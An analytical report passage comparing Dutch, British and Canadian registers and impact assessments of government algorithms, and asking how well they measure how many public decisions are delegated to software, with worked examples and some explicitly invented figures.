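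Nieuwenhuizen argued that registering has value despite these gaps because it disciplines officials. This is a good argument for keeping an incomplete register, but it is weaker where officials can copy the answers. Since February 2024, the register's online form has offered ready-made descriptions from suppliers, initially nine, mostly for products that municipalities buy. An official who accepts the supplier's text saves time but may never work through the questions.

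### Reading the growth in records

The number of records rose 37%, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. By 5 June 2026 it had reached 1,450, 40% above the July figure. Over the same eleven months, the number of affiliated bodies grew 9%, from 471 to 513.

New members explain only a small part of the 40% increase in records. In July 2025 there were 2.2 records per affiliated body, so 42 new bodies would add about 92 records at that rate. The other 324 or so reflect a rise in the average to 2.8. That rise could mean that offices were using more algorithms or that they were working through a backlog of unregistered ones, so automation may not have grown by 40%.

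The register grew by 251 records between August and December 2025, and by 115 in the next four months. Ministries had promised to register all high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and several had chosen the same deadline for their impactful algorithms. The faster growth before the deadline was probably due to offices registering a backlog of algorithms they already used, rather than a temporary rise in the adoption of new ones.

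The letters support this explanation. In mid-2025, the justice and asylum ministries had 18 algorithms due for publication by the end of the year, and the tax authority had 45 still to process. If they all kept to their plans, up to 63 of the 272 records added to the register between July and December described algorithms already on an internal list. Some of these algorithms might not have been in operation, since the tax authority expected to drop a few before they went live.

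Repeated products also inflate the count. Many municipalities buy the same software for civil affairs, such as registering a birth or a change of address, and each one publishes its own record. One of the ten recent records covers such a product. Its description begins with "Residents of Dutch municipalities" and doesn't mention a town, as one would expect of a text written for many customers. When a supplier offers a template, dozens of towns can register within a few weeks software they have used for years.

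Start dates would help separate new use from late reporting. Suppose that, of the 416 records added since July 2025, 250 had a start date before that month, 66 had a later one and 100 had none (an invented split). The 250 older systems belong in the July total, which rises from 1,034 to 1,284. If the 100 undated systems are also old, the starting total is 1,384 and growth is 66, or about 5%. If they are all new, growth is 166 on a starting total of 1,284, or about 13%. The analyst would not know the exact rate but could rule out the 40% obtained by counting all 416 records as new. A careful analyst would also restore any records that bodies had removed and exclude systems that were not in use.

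If sixty towns register the same civil affairs software, it is better to keep all sixty records and group them by product, because merging them into one would hide how many offices rely on it. Recent start dates across the group would mean that the software was spreading quickly and making many towns dependent on one supplier, whereas start dates in 2018 would mean that the towns had been late to register software they already used.

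The ten recent records show the difficulty. Their list gives the date of the last change, not the start date, so a record corrected in April 2026 may describe a system from any year. Some summaries name a commercial product, such as Microsoft Copilot or Actonomy's recruitment software, but the one for civil affairs does not. An analyst would have to download the complete records, which the register has offered as spreadsheets since January 2024, and match suppliers and near-identical descriptions.

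Even perfect dates and names would not show what the systems do. Only three of the ten systems have an obvious part in decisions about particular people or organisations: the care-provider priorities, the civil affairs checks and the recruitment software. The rest include a programming aid, a tool for blacking out private information and an analysis of satellite frequencies. The register classes the satellite analysis and a trial of Copilot as impactful. Ten records that happened to change in the same fortnight are not a fair sample, but an analyst could sort all 1,450 in the same way. The resulting count of decision-making systems would be a better measure of delegation than the total number of records.

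Where a record has no start date, the register's web archive, which staff update daily, could show when the record first appeared. The office must have reported the system by that date. The archive could also reveal a burst of identical entries, but not how long the software had been running before the office reported it.

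## The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools on GOV.UK, the government's website. Unlike the Dutch template, the ATRS template has a field for the frequency and scale of a tool's use. If departments entered the number of decisions in that field, an analyst would have one of the figures needed to measure delegation.

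### From voluntary standard to mandate

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and let public bodies decide whether to use it. Each record had a short first tier for the general public and a longer second tier for specialists such as journalists and researchers. Officials planned to start with tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and tools that affect decisions, according to Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), a post on a civil service blog.

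The government made the standard mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024. A month later, it opened a larger online repository and revised the template to help offices describe different uses of the same commercial model (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024). In December 2024 it published the detailed rules on which bodies and tools the mandate covers, and in May 2025 it released version 4 of the template.

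The mandate had little effect at first. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will immediately submit their records. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted to the Guardian that the public sector had not taken the need for transparency about algorithms seriously enough. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes his remarks in *How is AI being used in UK government*.

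After that the register grew quickly. According to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), it had 59 records on 8 May 2025, of which 53 were less than a year old. That implies about six records in May 2024. By July 2025 there were over 70, according to a minister's parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The total reached 125 in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Das and Guha counted 133 in a global comparison of registers that summer. The most recent count, from August 2026, is 136 records from 73 public bodies. It comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project that collected every published record.

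One official figure does not fit this series. On 28 November 2025, another minister told Parliament that the total was "over 36" (an answer also reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The May blog post had described 36 records as recent additions, 26 from central government and its agencies and 10 from local and devolved bodies, so the minister may have given an old count of additions as the total. Anyone relying on ministers' answers would conclude that the register had halved in four months.

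A new record can also describe a system that is decades old. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, has drafted a record for the method it uses to divide teaching funds between universities and colleges. The method dates largely from the early 1990s, and the regulator notes that nobody recorded which alternatives its predecessor considered.

### Which tools departments must register

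The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) makes the standard mandatory for all central government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The rollout began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. Councils and police forces may publish records voluntarily, and some do.

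The standard covers a tool if it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the public. Influence is significant when the tool meaningfully assists, supplements or fully automates the process, so scoring and triage can qualify. A process has public effect if, for example, it has legal or economic consequences for people or organisations, or determines whether someone receives a benefit. The tool must also have reached at least the pilot stage. When an office retires a registered tool, it must update the record to show this.

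Whether software is in scope depends on how an office uses it, not how advanced it is. A program that converts handwriting to text is out of scope in an archive but can be in scope if it reads paper application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and spoil their applications. This test suits a measure of delegation better than the Dutch high-risk category, which depends on the AI Act. However, the policy defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", so an office could conclude that a rule refusing every claim above an income limit is too simple to register, even if the rule decides thousands of claims without an official.

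The register makes little distinction between in-scope tools that assist decisions and those that automate them. The Warm Home Discount tool issues energy bill rebates without any action from the recipient. Another tool helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and the Foreign Office's tool suggests guidance to British people abroad. Each counts as one entry in the total. Readers can filter the UK government's online list by organisation, policy area, type of technology, phase and region, but not by degree of automation or number of decisions.

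The exemptions come from freedom of information law. To decide what to publish, a department imagines that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. If it would release everything, it publishes the full record. If it would black out some details, it removes them or makes them more general. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The government expects the last case to be rare, and it warns departments against using suppliers' commercial interests as a broad excuse for secrecy.

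The policy recommends marking an empty field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason, so readers can often tell when a record omits a detail. They have no such sign when a whole record is missing, and an analyst would need at least a published count of withheld tools, as with the Dutch internal lists.

In a dispute over an information request that reached the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cited the rule that departments need not publish exempt information. This would be a circular reason for refusing a request, because the rule's exemptions come from the law that governs such requests.

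The scope policy sets no penalty for failing to publish. The closest thing to enforcement is a question in the controls on digital spending. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments that request approval for certain high-risk projects must explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish records. A department that answers "no" must give its reasons, but its request is not automatically rejected. Because the question arises when a department wants to spend money, it puts little pressure on offices whose tools are already running.

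The government also did not favour a legal duty when a parliamentarian asked about one after the 2023 white paper on AI regulation. In an answer available on Parallel Parliament, it said the standard was still maturing.

### What the template asks for

The template has always included most of the fields relevant to delegation. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) lists all the fields, describes what belongs in each and marks some as required.

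| Field in 2021 | What an office should enter | Marked as required |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of usage | How regularly it uses the tool, for example decisions per month | No |
| Process integration | How much influence the tool has on the decision | No |
| Human decisions | Which decisions people take, including options for review | Yes |
| Appeals and review | How the public can have a decision reviewed | Yes |

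An office could therefore satisfy the 2021 standard by describing its staff's role without saying how many decisions were made. The compulsory field for the tool's phase was meant to include the dates when the entry was created and updated, but those dates don't show when the tool went into service.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) includes a fictional example of a good record, for a council that allocates secondary school places by algorithm. The tool makes about 3,000 decisions a year, one for each new pupil. Officers can override its recommendations, and parents can appeal within two weeks. The council counts how many decisions officers override and how many appeals succeed.

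An analyst could use those counts to calculate a delegation share. Suppose officers change 90 of the 3,000 allocations, and staff allocate another 300 places by hand to children who move during the year (the 90 and the 300 are invented). The tool's unchanged recommendations then make up 2,910 of the council's 3,300 allocations, a delegation share of about 88%.

Even this model record omits the override figure, though it mentions that the council collects it. The human review is also hard to judge. The admissions team "sense checks" the allocations before one director approves them all. If officers change only 3% of the results, the tool may be very accurate, or the officers may have checked only a few results closely.

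The current template still has a field for frequency and scale. The UK government's page for the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, tells public bodies to complete all sections. Newer records from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, appear to follow version 4. They have a section headed "Deployment Context", and the field formerly called "human decisions and review" is now "human review".

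That small change could matter, because a question about human decisions prompts an office to list what people still decide, whereas an office can answer a question about human review by describing how staff maintain the software. In HMRC's *Organisational Listening Tool*, a record for software that processes comments from the public, the review field covers bug reports, fortnightly discussions with key users and a refresh of some models every three months. These activities help keep the tool working, but they don't show how much it affects HMRC's decisions about its services.

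### What departments enter

According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the government presents the records as evidence that trained staff remain involved whenever a tool speeds up decisions. Five records from the DWP and HMRC, which both handle huge numbers of individual cases, give an idea of how far the entries support this. They cover the listening tool, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* and *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, HMRC's *VAT Return Analysis Tool* and an HMRC chatbot.

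| Tool | Scale of use in the record | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| DWP: flags urgent messages | About 2 million messages a month | Add or remove flags |
| DWP: matches medical conditions | Weekday working hours; 780,000 cases since July 2020, under another heading | Correct the match, then decide the claim |
| HMRC: displays VAT data | About 5,500 officers with a licence | Use the output in compliance checks |
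| HMRC: digests public comments | 250 views a month, 185 users | Suggest changes and report bugs |
| HMRC: chatbot | 5.48 million interactions in about eleven months | Take over when a chat moves to an adviser |

Only the record for urgent messages gives a monthly number of cases in the frequency field. The medical matching record has a usable total in the section on benefits, where a program searching the frequency field would miss it. The HMRC figures in the table count licences, views and interactions rather than decisions, though these may be sensible measures of those tools. The two DWP records specify what staff may change, but not how often they change it. These five records show that offices interpret the same field in incompatible ways, though they are too few to show how common such answers are among the 136.

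#### Urgent messages

People who receive Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can write to their case managers through an online journal. The Department for Work and Pensions' model searches each message for words and phrases, weights them and estimates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, a red flag appears on the case manager's screen. Staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

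The record gives unusually detailed performance figures. In 2024, the model had a precision of 15.3%, which is the share of flagged messages that were urgent, and a recall of 79.7%, which is the share of urgent messages that it flagged. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it therefore flagged 797 and missed 203, and it also flagged roughly 4,400 messages that were not urgent. The DWP expects low precision because urgent messages are rare. It also concedes that some urgent messages in its data may be mislabelled, because the staff who originally flagged them looked only at messages with certain keywords. The model's true recall may therefore be lower than 79.7%.

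The DWP has delegated the order in which staff read messages. Case managers can remove a flag after reading a message, and might do so often, given how many flags are wrong. But a high override rate would not mean that they had kept control of the process, because the more serious error is a missed message, which nobody can correct until someone reads it in the ordinary queue. The record has "N/A" under appeals, although a person in danger might have good reason to object to a late reply.

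The volume of messages also shows why an analyst should not add up outputs from different tools. Two million messages a month make 24 million a year, while Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm* reports that the DWP paid about 1.4 million Universal Credit advances in 2024–25. A combined total would consist mostly of message flags, obscuring the decisions about whether someone gets an advance.

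#### Medical conditions

The other DWP record concerns Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits their work. Applicants describe their condition in their own words, and the tool matches the description to a term on the DWP's list. Another program uses the closest match to register the claim. An agent then reviews the case, corrects the match if necessary and decides whether to award the benefit.

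Between 2020 and 2024, the tool matched conditions by comparing spellings. It matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure, for example, and got 35% of conditions right, leaving agents to handle the other 65%. In 2024, the DWP switched to a language model that compares meanings. The model was right in 87% of 360 test cases, and the DWP reports a later monthly average of 91.4%. If agents corrected every wrong match and no right ones, the override rate would have fallen from about 65% to about 9%.

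A count of tools would not show this change, since the office had one matching tool both before and after the upgrade. The DWP delegated much more of the matching in 2024, but the number of claims may not have changed, and an agent still made the final decision. A yearly override rate would have shown the change.

The 9% is only an estimate of how often agents override the tool, because it is based on the tool's accuracy rather than on agents' decisions. Tired or hurried agents could accept wrong matches, which would make the override rate lower than the error rate. The DWP lists the possibility that human review might not be meaningful as a risk. Its safeguards are training and an on-screen task that reminds agents to check the code for the condition. The department also planned to check a sample of live matches after the upgrade, but the record says it had not yet done so because operational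 staff seemed content with the accuracy. The record does not explain how the DWP calculated the 91.4%.

The DWP's account of who decides is inconsistent as well. The record states that the tool does not make a decision, but then refers to eligibility as "the decision being made at the point by the system", with an agent overseeing. This may be careless drafting, since the rest of the record assigns the award to an agent. When The Independent reported on the tool, a spokesperson said that a caseworker always makes the decision on a benefit award. An opinion article in Computer Weekly used the same record to argue that putting a person in the process does not guarantee meaningful involvement. Both could be right, since a caseworker could formally make every decision without checking the tool's output carefully.

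### What "all identified tools" means

In *Working in the open*, a progress page on its plans for digital government, the Government Digital Service announced that departments had published records for all their in-scope tools by the end of 2025. It said this gave "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. But the commitment covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded arm's-length bodies.

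Each department identifies its own tools through an appointed contact, who asks around the organisation, maps the tools in scope and oversees the records. If a department has 20 tools in scope and its contact finds eight, publishing eight records registers every tool it identified but only 40% of those in scope. The contact is more likely to hear about a large project with its own team than about a scoring feature inside software that a regional office bought years ago.

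Excluding arm's-length bodies leaves out many of the offices that deal with the public. Under the scope policy, the prison and probation service and the Land Registry must eventually comply. The Government Digital Service began a campaign to help such bodies map their tools in July 2025, after the cut-off for the departments' commitment.

The register grew from over 70 records in July 2025 to 125 in April 2026. Because of the cut-off, any record that a department published to meet the commitment described a tool it already knew about in March 2025. Much of the increase may therefore come from departments clearing a backlog of records, as probably happened in the Netherlands before its deadline.

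In March 2026, the Government Digital Service examined how well the records increased public understanding and trust. The results do not show how complete the register is.

### Tools that outsiders found missing

The DWP published its first record, for medical matching, in February 2025, a year after the mandate. It was still the department's only record around the middle of that year, when Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reported that the DWP was using 12 AI technologies, including one to assess claims for Universal Credit advances. By August 2026, Tesseract counted six DWP records, tying the department with the technology ministry for the most.

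Some of the 12 technologies may have been outside the scope rule, so the single record may cover more than one-twelfth of those in scope. The model for advances is harder to exclude, because it refers some claims to officials, who then decide whether to pay, and the policy explicitly includes tools with a scoring or triage function. The department had registered a tool that helps agents enter a medical condition before one that selects people for checks.

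The DWP nevertheless has the kind of data needed to measure delegation to the advances model. It published a fairness analysis of the model separately from the register. Civil Service World reports that the analysis found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, and that it also examined how likely officials were to reject an advance after a referral. The DWP must therefore know how many claims the model referred and what officials did with them. An analyst who also had the total numbers of advances paid and refused could work out how much the model shaped the results.

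In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch examined three large DWP programmes and found that the department was withholding information it had previously released. The department considered even the programming languages too sensitive to publish. The group also complained that the DWP kept its data protection assessments secret or heavily redacted them, according to Computer Weekly. Fraud prevention can justify hiding how a model scores claims, but it is a weak reason for hiding how many claims the model scores, since that figure would hardly help anyone evade detection.

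Public Law Project keeps an unofficial list, the Tracking Automated Government register, which its *ATRS joint letter* (2024) recommends for further information. This second list allows a rough check on the official register's coverage. To use invented figures, if outsiders knew of 40 tools within the scope rule and found 10 of them in the official register, coverage would be about 25%, provided that the 40 were typical. They probably would not be, since campaigners look hardest at welfare, policing and immigration. The check would still be informative for those areas, where errors can do serious harm.

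Ministers have generally answered questions about transparency by pointing to the standard. In November 2024, an MP cited a Public Law Project report comparing five jurisdictions and asked whether public bodies should have to give the people concerned an explanation of decisions that AI made or supported. The minister replied that departments and arm's-length bodies were drafting ATRS records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A record describes a tool in general, so a claimant could not learn from it why an office had refused her claim.

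In February 2026, another MP asked whether the technology department kept or planned a register of AI systems across government. The minister again referred to the ATRS and its phased rollout (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). But the ATRS was never meant to list every AI system. Its scope rule excludes many tools that have no direct role in decisions about particular people or organisations, including some that could influence what the government does.

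### Policy models and office assistants

The scope policy excludes most models that support broad policymaking, such as statistical models that estimate demand for a public service or forecast flood risk, energy use or staffing needs. The government has separate guidance on the quality of such models, the Aqua Book, and the policy states that models covered by that guidance will typically fall outside the ATRS. The policy also names the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised on long-term infrastructure, as a likely example of an organisation that need not register anything, because it did not serve the public directly.

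This boundary makes sense for a register meant to help people affected by individual decisions, but it leaves anyone measuring political delegation with the same gap as the Dutch register. A demand forecast can determine how many hospital beds or prison places a government pays for, and so affect more people than many of the chatbots in the register.

Some tools that influence policy are in scope. They include software that summarises responses to a public consultation, even if officials only use the summary later to write legislation, because the software does the first analysis of what people submitted. The government also includes the QCOVID model, a piece of population statistics, because it directly determined which patients were added in February 2021 to the list of people advised to shield from the coronavirus. The Office for Students' funding formula is another borderline case, since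 it applies the regulator's priorities to allocate money to particular institutions. An analyst could use records like these to study how software enters policymaking, but could not treat them as a representative sample.

The exclusion of office assistants may matter more as officials use them for more of their work. The policy's example is a civil servant who uses Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings. Departments do not have to register this ad hoc use because, in the government's view, it involves no significant decision or contact with the public.

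That is reasonable for the minutes of a routine meeting, but the same assistant can summarise a case file or draft advice to a minister. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a dedicated tool that summarises barring referrals, with citations to the source material. If a caseworker produced a similar summary with a general assistant, the effect on the case could be the same, but the department's contact might never learn of it. Regular use of this kind should fall within the policy's scope under its test, because the summary could influence a decision about a particular person. But someone would first have to notice that scattered individual use had become part of how the office decides cases.

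Advice to ministers is even further outside the standard's scope, because it doesn't concern a particular claimant's case. Under the current scope rule, officials in a housing department could use an AI assistant to rank the options for every new policy, and the department would not have to publish any records.

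## Canada's directive, impact assessments and AI register

In 2019 Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, issued a directive that requires departments to assess the risks of an automated decision system and publish the results before using it. The government did not publish a register of its AI systems until November 2025, more than six years later. The directive covers systems used in decisions about people and businesses, even if they don't use AI. The register includes AI systems that play no part in decisions, so many systems fall under only one of the two.

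### Which decisions the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, judging whether someone may enter Canada, approving a medicine and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive would probably cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, although the city stated in its record that the model did not involve automated decision-making.

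The directive covers decision support as well as automation. A program that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of an applicant's file is in scope even when the officer makes the final decision. On paper, this closes the gap that the British standard leaves for general office assistants. If a Canadian officer asks a chatbot to summarise a file before ruling on eligibility, the department should already have assessed the chatbot, but someone there would still have to notice that the officer was using it.

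The directive does not cover systems that apply clear legal rules without replacing anyone's judgement. The guide's example is a system that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulations set that age. It is debatable whether this amounts to delegation, since legislators made the choice and the software only applies it. But a count based on the directive, like one based on the British standard, could miss systems that use simple rules to decide cases without an official.

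The exclusion also makes the count depend on who wrote the rule. Software that applies an income limit for a grant is in scope if officials set the limit using their own judgement, but the same software could drop out of scope if Parliament later writes that limit into law.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt under its founding law, and so is an agency that promotes foreign investment. The armed forces are also exempt, although the defence department is not. National security systems are formally out of scope, but the Government of Canada asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. The tax agency's exemption limits measurement the most, because tax offices make very many decisions about individuals. The British and Dutch tax authorities publish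 records.

The directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and to older ones they have significantly modified since. Security patches and routine retraining don't count as significant modifications. A program from 2015 could therefore still handle thousands of claims a year without an assessment, as long as the department only maintains it. The directive covers pilots whose output affects real clients, but not tests on sample data.

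The directive covers almost no political delegation. Research, programme evaluation and the drafting of documents are not administrative decisions, because they don't affect any particular client's rights. The guide encourages departments to follow the directive when AI supports policy decisions, but they are not required to.

### From answers to an impact level

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system in scope. The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to mitigate it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (May 2026), a project team should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version and must review it on a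 schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Points from the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and points from the mitigation questions add up to a separate score of at most 77. The table below shows the maximum for each area, with invented scores for a system that helps decide training grant applications.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Training grant (invented) |
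|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, groups affected | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System: capabilities, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain results, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision: what the system decides or supports | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income, the environment | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data: personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 | 32 |
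| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Other mitigation: data quality, fairness of procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level III, "high impact" (51% to 75%). But the mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, and a project that reaches 80% has 15% deducted from its raw score. This lowers the score to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II, "moderate impact".

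With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the project would have reached only 79%, received no deduction and stayed at Level III. The deduction moves any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. Level III requires a person to make the final decision and Level II does not, so a team that wants full automation has a strong reason to find one more safeguard. The safeguard may be worth having, for example an audit trail or an easier way to appeal, but the level reflects how well a department manages the risk as well as how serious the decision is.

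The instructions may also lower impact levels. If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a team that knows little about a supplier's product could end up with a lower impact level than one that has studied it closely.

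The level is a poor measure of how much of a decision the system makes. The area that describes the decision has one question, worth at most 8 of the 169 points (less than 5%), while impact and data together are worth 107 points (63%). A tool that only advises officers but draws on medical records could easily score higher than one that issues fishing permits by itself.

The questionnaire draws on information that is useful for measuring delegation. Before starting it, teams should know whether the system will "inform, contribute to or make" the decision, and how it will assist or replace the judgement of a human decision maker. The individual answers about automation would be a better measure of delegation than the overall impact level, which combines them with answers about security classifications and consultation.

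Comparisons over time also need care. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions, and a system could change level after a reassessment simply because the questions had changed.

### When a person must make the final decision

The table gives the requirements in the text of the directive as it stood in April 2024, with the score ranges from May 2026.

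| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | No requirement |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | The system | No requirement |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person | The Treasury Board |

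Other duties also increase with the level. A Level I system needs no outside review, while at Level IV at least two outside experts must review the system, and the department publishes the review or a summary.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. A person very probably must still make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. Officials kept this rule in their draft for the review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and in May 2026 the assessment page still described human involvement as increasing with the impact level.

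The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments are meant to increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability, improve testing and monitoring, and ensure consistency with other policies. The 2026 assessment page matches the draft on several points. Departments must now approve their assessments as well as review and update them, and they must meet a second reporting requirement. In the draft, this requirement was to send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent before launching it.

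The draft's most useful proposal for measuring delegation was that departments document every kind of human override, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use what they learned to correct problems. The government's summary of the final amendments mentions monitoring but not overrides, so it is unclear whether this proposal survived. If it did, Canadian departments should now have the figures needed to calculate an override rate, which few British or Dutch records contain. Departments might not publish these figures, since the draft only required them to keep a record. The draft also proposed that the Secretariat publish an annual summary of departments' reports, which would be a good place to include override figures.

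The draft also described human involvement more fully. The 2024 text required "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision for systems at Level III or IV, but a person could meet the second requirement by approving the system's recommendations without checking them. The draft added that people would review the recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and could override them. This is closer to meaningful human involvement, although the draft set no limit on an officer's caseload and no minimum time for a review.

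A published level therefore gives an analyst an upper limit on delegation. A system at Level III or IV does not formally decide any case alone if the department obeys the directive. A system at Level I or II may decide every case alone or only summarize cases for an officer, so counting all these systems as automated would overstate formal automation. Counting Level III and IV decisions as human would miss officers who approve whatever the system recommends.

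### The published assessments

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data. Veterans Affairs Canada has published one for a mental health benefit and one for software that supports decisions on disability benefits. The Public Health Agency's assessment from October 2021 covers the part of the ArriveCAN travel app that recognised proof of vaccination. The portal also has an assessment for the modernisation of the passport programme. The employment and transport agencies and the federal police have also used the process, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024).

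The portal offers assessments as PDFs and as machine-readable JSON files. An analyst could extract the answer to the same multiple-choice question from every assessment and compare departments without interpreting hundreds of paragraphs. This is an advantage over the Dutch and British registers, where offices describe human involvement in their own words.

The modification dates on the portal may not show when departments reviewed their assessments. Three of these assessments, first released in 2021, 2022 and 2024, were last modified on 20 or 21 November 2024. As with the Amsterdam records, this looks more like a bulk update than three separate reviews. An assessment written before a system launches also describes what the department planned. The team can write that officers will be able to override the system, but it can't yet report how often they do.

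Compliance appears to be poor, although the best-known figure is hard to interpret. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) cites the Canadian Tracking Automated Government register, an independent list from the Starling Centre at Western University (Public Law Project keeps a British list of the same name). Only 4% of the 303 automated tools on the Canadian list, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment.

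Some of the other 96% may not have needed an assessment, because they are older than April 2020, only apply legislated criteria, or belong to bodies that the directive doesn't bind. The compliance rate would be the number of published assessments divided by the number of tools that needed one. If only 60 of the 303 tools needed an assessment (an invented figure) and the 12 with assessments were among them, compliance would be 20%, which is still low but five times the headline figure.

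The Treasury Board Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance. The consequences of non-compliance can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, but a department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a review board for an exception. This makes the directive legally stronger than the British mandate, which sets no penalty. However, the gap in published assessments suggests that the possibility of penalties has not been enough to ensure full compliance.

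### Visa applications

Immigration shows why a measure of delegation should treat approvals and refusals separately. Judging whether someone may enter Canada is an administrative decision. The directive covers sorting applications by complexity if a machine sets the criteria, but not sorting them by a clear legal criterion such as age. An immigration office could sort the same applications both ways and would have to assess only the first.

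The human involvement rule applies equally to decisions for and against the applicant. A system may make either kind without an officer at Level I or II, but not at Level III or IV. A department can set stricter limits, for instance by letting a triage system approve simple applications and sending all others to officers.

Suppose an office with this arrangement receives 100,000 visa applications in a year. The system approves 40,000, and officers approve 35,000 and refuse 25,000 (all invented figures). The system makes 40% of all decisions and 53% of the approvals, but none of the refusals. A minister could truthfully say that a person makes every refusal, and a critic could reply that software makes most of the approvals.

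Neither figure would measure the effect of the sorting. Officers see only the applications that the system doesn't clear as straightforward. Those applicants wait longer, and officers may read their files with more suspicion than if simple and difficult applications arrived together. To test this, the office could send officers some of the simple applications too, without telling them which ones the system would have approved, and compare the results. An override rate could not detect this effect, because the system makes no recommendation on the cases that officers decide.

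The federal AI register shows only part of this work. It includes AI-assisted medical and immigration assessments at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the department that handles visas. But Das and colleagues found no entry named Chinook, a tool with a documented role in processing visitor visas and study and work permits, even though researchers had already raised concerns about it.

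Das and colleagues allow that the department may have left Chinook out on purpose or listed it under another name. Or officials may not regard it as AI. That would be a reasonable ground for leaving it out of an AI register, but not for ignoring the directive, which also covers simple software that presents information from several sources to an officer. It also makes little difference to a study permit applicant whether the program that shaped the officer's reading of her file used machine learning.

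### The AI register of November 2025

The government presented the register mainly as a tool for efficiency. It would show departments what others had built, which would reduce duplication and help them find better ways to work. Each entry gives a system's name, purpose, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources and results. It also names the developer, any supplier and any personal information banks (a department's collections of personal data) involved. No field gives the number of cases, the override rate or the degree of automation.

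Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries in the register. They counted the answers in fields such as status, main users and supplier. The first author then coded the descriptions using ADMAPS, a framework for studying algorithms in public agencies that covers the software, the procedures around it and staff discretion. All four researchers discussed and revised the codes, but they did not measure how often separate coders would agree. They worked only from the register, so their findings concern how departments describe their systems rather than how staff use them.

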